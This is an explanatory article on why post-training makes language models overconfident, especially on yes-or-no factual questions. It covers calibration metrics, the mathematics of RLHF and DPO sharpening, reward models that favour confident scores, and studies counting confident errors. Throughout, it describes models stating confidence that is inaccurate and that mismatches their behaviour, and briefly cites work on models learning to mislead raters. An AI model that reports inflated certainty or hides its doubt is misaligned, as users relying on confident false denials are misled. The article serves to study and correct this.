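# Post-training, calibration and overconfident yes-or-no answers in language models

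## Calibration, confidence and yes-or-no questions

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, then picks one. Developers first train it only to predict text, which gives a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Assistants get some factual questions wrong, and readers would like a warning when that is likely. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When calibration is poor, wrong answers sound as confident as right ones. The problem is especially clear with yes-or-no questions, because a bare "no" doesn't show how uncertain the answer was.

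U.S. federal law requires every state to let people who receive unemployment benefits have federal income tax withheld at a rate of 10%. States may also offer to withhold state income tax, and some do. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) ask, jurisdiction by jurisdiction, whether claimants can choose to have state income tax withheld. The question is part of LaborBench, a set of about 3,700 questions and answers that they built from a 200-page comparison of state laws, which government lawyers take about six months to update. For Mississippi, the answer is yes, according to a U.S. Department of Labor table that gives the law as of January 2021.

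Suppose a claimant asks an assistant whether a provision exists, and the assistant wrongly answers "no". This is a false denial, meaning that it rejects something true, and it gives her no reason to look further. "No, with 60% confidence" is also false, but if the assistant is well calibrated, she can infer that about four in ten such answers are wrong. "I don't know" is an abstention, which doesn't mislead her but doesn't help her either. "I found no provision" describes a search. It can be true even if the provision exists, and its usefulness depends on where the assistant searched. If the assistant answered from memory without searching, the statement is uninformative.

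Mississippi either offers the option or does not, so the 60% describes the model's knowledge rather than the law. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more training data or a look at the statute would reduce it. They distinguish it from uncertainty in the question itself, such as when a question has several valid answers.

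### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of its answers that are right equals its confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A model that gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets nine right is underconfident.

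Real answers come with many different confidence levels, so researchers sort them into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If the ten answers above are the whole test, the ECE is 0.30. Adding ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right, lowers it to 0.15, because half the answers are now in a bin with no gap between accuracy and confidence.

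The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, where the outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures, but they can disagree. ECE has a well-known loophole: as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out, a model that attaches its own average accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero. It also gives its right and wrong answers identical scores. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has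 higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The same ten answers, six of them right, show how far the measures can part:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 50% on the four wrong | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

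The middle row has by far the best ECE, but a claimant would much prefer the bottom row, where every 90% answer is right and every wrong answer is given with 50% confidence. The bottom row has the best Brier score because that score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score equals a squared form of the calibration error, minus a term called resolution that grows as confidence sorts answers into better and worse groups, plus a term that depends only on how many answers are right.

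*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives a practical example of this loophole. It compares confidence signals on 842 factual and mathematical questions, which small open Qwen2.5 models answered correctly 28% of the time. One signal was the model's stated confidence after a calibration step, and another was the agreement among ten answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the average accuracy. But agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

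When a model's confidence scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, removing errors through abstention also removes many right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a quarter of its answers wrong and an AUROC of 0.71, in line with published results on factual questions. To cut the errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about the best in the work they reviewed, it still had to withhold around 28%.

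### Three places to read confidence

All these formulas take a confidence number as given, but a language model has more than one. The answer probability is the probability that the model produces a particular answer. For the Mississippi question, it can be measured by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. If these are 0.33 and 0.22, with the rest spread over other openings, "no" has 40% of their combined probability. Users normally don't see these figures. If they ask, they see stated confidence, which is a number or a phrase such as "80% sure" that the model writes out. They also see the wording of the answer, where "no", "probably not" and "I don't think so" suggest different degrees of doubt without a number.

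The evidence suggests that the three measures are not versions of a single quantity. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit of language models' reliability, found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above answer probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between raw stated confidence and the other signals they measured.

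The study also compares the models' stated confidence with their behaviour. In one format the models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In another they could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that really was 90% sure should never pass. But the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

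A model writes its stated confidence as text after the answer, and that text need not match the probabilities that produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested the link by intervening on a model's internal state just before the answer begins, where the answer probabilities form. The interventions did not change the confidence the model then stated. The signal that did affect it appeared only after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model separately assesses how well the question and answer fit together.

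Answer probability measures how likely a piece of text is in a given context, which depends on more than whether the text is true, so a correct answer in unusual words can have a low probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had an average probability score of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The AUROC of answer probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. A researcher could therefore report that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better or worse than answer probability does, depending on which prompt was used to score the answers, a choice that many papers mention only in passing, if at all.

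Wording is the vaguest of the three. People disagree about what hedges mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites surveys in which some readers took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others took it to mean one near 50%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models also use hedges inconsistently, with the same phrase accompanying quite different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions to the next. A yes-or-no answer may also contain no hedge at all. A model that always picks its most probable word will write the same "no" whether that word has a probability of 55% or 99%.

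### The stages of post-training

Base models learn only to predict text. Several kinds of further training then shape how an assistant answers, and each changes the probabilities just described.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of post-training. Developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or other models, and adjust the model so that those answers become more probable. The model learns the content of the examples and also their style, including how often the answers are hedged.

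Preference tuning works from comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the older method, developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Raters are then equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and they prefer an answer with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. When the comparisons come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

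Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Both methods train the model toward the raters' preferences, so if raters prefer a crisp "no" to a hedged one, the model will become more likely to give the crisp one.

In some fields, such as mathematics, a program can check answers against a known solution, so no rater is needed. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This ignores confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets no more than a mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say most benchmarks have the same problem, and hold post-training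 partly responsible for poor calibration in current models.

### What yes-or-no questions hide

A blind guess is almost always wrong when a question has thousands of possible answers, but it is right half the time on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer. An accuracy of 60% is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. Sensible confidence in the chosen answer also has a narrower range on yes-or-no questions, from 50% to 100%, because someone who is 30% sure of "no" is 70% sure of "yes" and should say "yes".

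Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a model's answers barely depend on the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with "probably", "might" and "must", and switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. One small model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 54.8% overall, but it answered "yes" to nearly everything, so it was right about 94% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and under 10% of the time when it was "no".

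They correct for this by reporting the lower of the two accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Some leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". The questions tested logic, so these figures do not carry over to factual questions, but the scoring method does.

For the tax question, count "yes, the state offers the option" as the positive answer. A "yes" for Texas is then a false positive, since Texas has no state income tax to withhold. A "no" for Mississippi is a false negative. The two mistakes have different costs: a claimant who gets the wrong "yes" will probably learn the truth when she asks the agency, while one who gets the wrong "no" may never ask. Recall is the measure that exposes false negatives. Of the cases where the right answer is "yes", it is the share that the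 system answers "yes":

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false negatives}}$$

About 30 of the 53 jurisdictions in the government's survey offered the option in 2021. A model that answered "no" for all of them would be right a little over 40% of the time, with a recall of zero. Without access to the statutes, one model that Hariri and Ho tested on their yes-or-no questions behaved similarly, with an accuracy of 56% and a recall of 11%. A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100%, so recall needs to be reported alongside precision, the share of the "yes" answers that are right.

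Overconfidence and a bias toward "no" are separate faults, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose a test asks whether various rules exist, and the correct answer is "no" 70% of the time. A model that always answers "no" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every rule that exists. Another model could give the right proportions of "yes" and "no" and report 99% confidence each time, yet wrongly answer "yes" to a quarter of the questions and wrongly answer "no" to another quarter.

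## Why reward training turns a slight leaning into a flat answer

Suppose a weather forecaster may say only "rain" or "no rain". On days when she thinks rain is 60% likely, she will be right most often if she always says "rain". She would then say "rain" on 100% of those days, although she thought it only 60% likely. Similarly, the probability that a language model says "yes" can differ from the probability that it gives to "yes" being true.

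A base model learns to predict text, so if "yes" is the answer to 60% of the questions of some kind, it gives "yes" a probability of about 60%. After reward training, the model's probabilities no longer track these frequencies, because the training makes well-rewarded answers more probable whether or not the new probabilities match any frequency in the world.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a graph showing that the base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's did not. Damien Laird, who blogs about forecasting, at first took this to mean that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He credits comments by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, with clearing up his confusion. If a reward-trained model has to say "yes" or "no", it gives the more likely answer every time, so its answer probability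 stops being an estimate of how likely that answer is to be true. In Laird's example, a chatbot asked how likely it is that someone will set foot on Mars by 2030 might have an 80% probability of replying "90%", and only the 90% is a forecast about Mars.

### From a 60% leaning to a 92% answer

Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, perhaps about whether various little-known rules exist. Let *p* be the share of them for which the right answer is "yes". The model says "yes" to all of them with the same probability, *q*, because they look alike to it. Training on text penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Over the whole group, the average penalty is

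$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Text prediction therefore pulls a model toward calibration, and so does supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same penalty. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument, with the condition that the training data must resemble the questions the model will face.

Now suppose that developers reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

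$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-p)+q(2p-1)$$

The reward is a straight line in *q*. If *p* is even slightly above one half, the reward is highest when the model says "yes" every time, and if *p* is slightly below, when it says "no" every time.

In practice the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference model, usually stops training short of that. Developers multiply the distance between the two models' probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) by a constant β and subtract it from the reward. The best possible trade-off has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

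$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the reference model's probability of answer *y* to question *x*, *r* is the reward, and *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of its reward. Dividing the formula for "yes" by the formula for "no" removes *Z*. For questions the model cannot tell apart, "yes" earns *p* on average and "no" earns 1 − *p*, a difference of 2*p* − 1, so

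$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{yes})}{\pi^*(\text{no})}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{no})}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of "yes" after training. If the reference model is calibrated and *p* is 0.6, the log-odds start at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training adds 0.2/0.1 = 2. The total of 2.41 corresponds to a probability of about 92%. With β = 0.05 it adds 4, and the probability is about 99%. Other starting points give the following probabilities of "yes":

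| Share of questions where "yes" is right (also the reference model's probability of "yes") | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 70% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Training gives the model in the 60% row no new information about any single question. Its "yes" is still right 60% of the time, so the 92%, read as confidence, is 32 points too high. Training does improve accuracy, though. If the reference model samples its answers according to its probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The trained model is right about 58% of the time because it gives the less likely answer less often.

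Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. Confidence fell toward zero on groups of questions where accuracy was low, and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain threshold. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which an answer with even a slight advantage gains probability at every update. Common methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) limit the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to near-certainty. The sharpening is not inevitable, since one of their five models, GLM-4 9B, had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.09 on all four of their classification tasks.

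### What a small bonus does to hedges

Most assistants can write "probably not" instead of "no". Suppose both wordings earn the same reward for accuracy, but "no" earns a bonus δ for being decisive. By the same formula, training divides the odds of the hedged wording by exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of about 20, so a model that used to hedge half of these answers would hedge about 5% of them.

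A bonus of 0.3 for decisiveness can come from a mild preference among raters. Under the standard formula that turns raters' choices into scores, it means that they pick the decisive version 57% of the time. Training on this bonus then removes almost all hedges from the model's answers.

The bonus matters most when raters cannot check the facts, because they then score answers on style instead of correctness. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in an experiment whose set-up it criticises as unrealistic. The reward model scored answers to questions about a story without access to the story, so it could not meaningfully reward correctness. A rater who compares two answers about an obscure regulation without looking it up is in a similar position.

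*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that reward models favour confidence. The study used pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from a standard test of reward models. The researchers added an instruction explaining the confidence scale and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether it was the better or the worse answer of its pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

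The assistants show the same bias. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. Each pair was a fine-tuned model and a later version that had also been preference-tuned, with PPO in one pair and DPO in the other. The fine-tuned models used a broad range of scores, while the later versions gave mostly high ones.

To test the cause, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favor high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers. Assistants trained with it were better calibrated than those trained with the original on the same prompts. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward model's bias toward high scores causes some of the overconfidence. It doesn't give a value for δ, because writing "Confidence: 9" differs from answering with a flat "no". It also doesn't show that human raters like high scores.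 The researchers note that preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models must have picked up the bias from something else.

There is less evidence about human raters. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains overconfidence partly by the claim that people reward assertive answers. It cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues for this claim but does not measure how strong the preference is.

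### Preference collapse

Sharpening also happens when raters disagree and the reward model represents their disagreement perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. If training maximises the score with no penalty for leaving the reference model, the trained model gives the first answer every time. They call this preference collapse because the minority's view disappears. Real splits are often much wider than 51 to 49, and they cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% among people who label such data.

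A penalty reduces the collapse but does not prevent it. Under the formula for reward scores, the raters' odds of preferring A to B equal exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). The optimum formula divides this difference in scores by β, so if the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 this is the tenth power, which turns a 51% preference into a 60% probability and a 60% preference into 98%. If the reference model already favours one answer, its odds multiply the result. More accurate scores would not help, because the distortion comes from the training objective.

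Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the same idea to explain poor calibration. They say collapse occurs when a model's probability for the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, exceeds the share of people who prefer it. In their account, collapse spreads to pairs of answers that no rater has compared, so on a multiple-choice question the model puts most of its probability on one option, even when that option is wrong.

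They support this with a version of Llama 3.1 that was clearly overconfident after DPO. That result fits the explanation, but rewards for correctness would sharpen the probabilities in the same way even if raters never disagreed. The difference matters for factual questions because a split among raters about which answer reads better is little evidence of whether a rule exists. A 98% probability that came from such a split therefore has even less to do with the truth than the 92% in the earlier example.

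### Why more DPO can mean more confidence

DPO aims at the same optimum. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, explains, the language model itself then acts as an implicit reward model. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}$$

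The margin Δ measures how much training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If many raters judge the same pair and 60% choose *w*, the average loss is lowest when βΔ = ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, Δ is about 4.1, which gives the 98% found above, and further training would not raise it.

If the data contain only one judgement of the pair, there is no such stopping point, because every increase in Δ lowers the loss further. The push toward a wider margin weakens as Δ grows but never reaches zero. It is proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>βΔ</sup>), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when βΔ reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4.

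Huang and colleagues apply this to claims that are absent from the reference model's knowledge, where the preferred and rejected answers start out with about the same tiny probability. The model can still lower the loss by raising one answer's score over the other's. They argue that it does so by scaling up the scores in its last layer, which produces near-certainty without supporting knowledge. Their proof shows that training never stops pushing the scores apart, but this is also true of well-supported claims. Experiments are needed to show that unsupported claims are affected most.

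Researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO for ten passes over the preference data and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. The score gap between the model's likeliest token and the runner-up grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth. A gap of 3.61 makes the top token about 37 times as likely as the runner-up, and a gap of 4.51 about 91 times. Wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after eight passes, then fell to 2,137 after ten. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, so the extra confidence did not come from extra knowledge.

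In a second version of the experiment, they removed the push once the margin reached a ceiling, which they set lower when the reference model was uncertain. After ten passes, this model made 1,480 such errors, and its accuracy was still 47.6%. Capping the margin clearly helped, but the capped model's ECE also rose, from 0.279 to 0.363, so the widening margin is not the whole explanation.

Training for ten passes is a stress test. After one pass, the ceiling prevented only 39 of the 1,630 confident errors, which suggests that a short DPO run adds little of this kind of overconfidence. In Qwen3-8B, which started with its probability spread more widely over possible answers, the gap did not keep growing. The safest conclusion is that DPO has no built-in limit on the margin when each pair has a single label, and that how far the margin grows depends on the model and the length of training.

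### When a flat answer is a fault

A flat answer is the best one available to a forecaster who may say only "rain" or "no rain", and to a model that must answer "yes" or "no". If the model answers "yes" with 99% probability but reports 60% confidence when asked, the user has lost nothing. Such an extreme answer probability is a problem for researchers and software that read it as confidence. It becomes a problem for the user when the reply also leaves out the doubt, either because the model has stopped hedging or because its stated confidence is too high.

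Reward training can also remove expressions of doubt other than hedges. If "I don't know" gets the same zero reward as a wrong answer, then at *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, training cuts the odds of the model answering "I don't know" rather than "yes" by a factor of about 400.

Post-training seems to make models' stated confidence less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. They asked the models how likely each option was to be correct and recorded the reply as a percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of the word "true". By all three measures, every post-trained model in its normal chat format had a higher calibration error than its base model.

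The "true" measure is itself an answer probability, so we would expect it to sharpen under the formula. The percentages and phrases are more informative, because a model can be certain to write "60%" and still be well calibrated. Their calibration also declined, so sharp answer probabilities are not the only fault. However, the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show how much of the decline comes from reward training. Base models are also a poor standard for calibration here, since most of them were already poorly calibrated when they stated percentages.

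Another limit of the derivation is that it can't explain a general bias toward "yes" or "no", because it works the same way for both. A 60% leaning toward either answer becomes a 92% probability of saying it, and an even split stays even. A bonus for decisive wording also favours a flat "yes" as much as a flat "no".

For the tax question, "yes" is right in about 30 of the 53 jurisdictions, and the formula can push a model toward the wrong answer in the rest. Suppose a calibrated model cannot tell the jurisdictions apart, and developers reward it for right answers with β = 0.1. It will end up saying "yes" about 83% of the time, which would usually mislead a claimant in Texas, where the right answer is "no", but not one in Mississippi, where it is "yes".

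A lean toward "no" therefore needs another cause. "No" may be the right answer to most of the training questions that the model cannot tell apart. If "yes" is right for 40% of them, a calibrated reference model has a recall of 40%, and training at β = 0.1 cuts it to 8%. The model then misses almost every rule that exists, even though it was never rewarded for saying "no" regardless of correctness. Raters may also slightly prefer denials. A bonus of 0.1 for "no" itself would turn an even split into a 73% probability of "no".

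## How much post-training inflates confidence on factual questions

In 2023, OpenAI published a graph showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. It was an early and widely cited sign that post-training can damage calibration, but it covered only one model, so it could not show how common the damage is.

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with five open models. They gave the base and post-trained versions of each model the same 22,267 questions, all with short answers such as the name of a person or place. About 12,500 came from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata facts about famous and obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 has a confidence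 of about 0.94. They focused on confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

| Model (base → post-trained) | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of answers at 95% or more that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
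| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The increase is this large partly because base models rarely reach 95% confidence, and confident correct answers also became about two to four times as common. The fourth column accounts for this by showing the share of confident answers that were wrong, which should be at most 5% for a well-calibrated model. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the post-trained models do.

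Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. If confidence had not changed, that drop would have added about 0.1 to the expected calibration error (ECE), but the ECE rose by 0.24 to 0.36. Most of the increase therefore came from higher confidence.

Accuracy may not have fallen. An appendix to the same paper breaks the results down by question set and shows accuracy rising after post-training. It also gives different counts for some models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, confident errors go from 92 to 924, a factor of 10 instead of 35. The large increase in confident errors is well supported, since both sets of results show it, but its exact size is uncertain.

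Faulty answer keys could also create an apparent increase in confident errors, because a confident right answer marked wrong is counted as one. To check, two reviewers examined 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had made them. They judged 493 to be real mistakes.

The figures do not carry over directly to yes-or-no questions, where the same training could have a larger or smaller effect.

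Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence were most common for subjects of low to middling fame, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Huang and colleagues also checked how highly the models ranked the right answer when they made these errors. On TriviaQA, where most subjects are familiar, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, where subjects are more obscure, it typically ranked 16th in Qwen3-8B and 42nd in Mistral-7B.

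### The chat format and the stages of training

An assistant normally receives a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from its own. To find out whether the template causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave the questions to post-trained models without it:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
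|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. These counts do not really support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the models themselves cause most of the overconfidence.

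The template mattered much less in a test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who measured answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Post-training without the template raised the ECE by an average of 0.131 across six open models, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027. Perhaps the template matters less when the model only has to pick a letter. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so a model can become more overconfident while it gets better at answering.

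Researchers need a copy of the model from each stage of post-training to see which stages increase overconfidence, and few developers release them. Huang and colleagues used TÜLU 3, a series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base model made 63 confident errors. Supervised fine-tuning raised the number to 258, DPO to 621, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 852. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 4% in the base model to 8%, 12% and 13% after the three successive stages. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length do not explain the increase.

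Supervised fine-tuning may have increased confidence because questions about obscure subjects don't resemble TÜLU 3's fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning penalty favors calibration, but it helps only with questions similar to those examples.

One weakness of these measurements is that they split the probability between answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoided this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on models of many sizes, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics.

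Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In a series built on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. Together with the TÜLU 3 results, this is stronger evidence that preference tuning harms calibration than that supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning raised confident errors in one series but did little harm in the other.

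Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why base models are calibrated over meanings even though they are trained only to predict tokens. Poor calibration makes a model worse at predicting text, so training tends to remove it, but only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons step by step cannot make this estimate, because its answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. As the theory predicts, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often only slightly more common than the next one.

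### Why asking again does not expose the error

A common way to check an answer is to ask the same question several times. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how evenly they are spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. If the method works, wrong answers should tend to have higher entropy than right ones. AUROC measures how often a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one.

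Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely better than chance. When they sampled ten new answers to questions that had produced confident errors, the same wrong answer came back in 68.4% of cases. This is partly true by definition, since an answer with a very high probability will usually recur. Repeated sampling is another way of estimating the answer's probability, so it can't reveal an error to which the model assigns a high probability.

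Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the same problem in two commercial models. They asked for three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash had made nine errors, and for four of them, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The same was true of two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. A user who asks three more times and gets the same "no" therefore learns little about whether it is right.

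Other quick fixes did little better in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Telling the model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 5.6% of the confident errors, but also about a third of the right answers. Discarding the least certain fifth of the answers with a confidence of 95% or more raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen3-8B.

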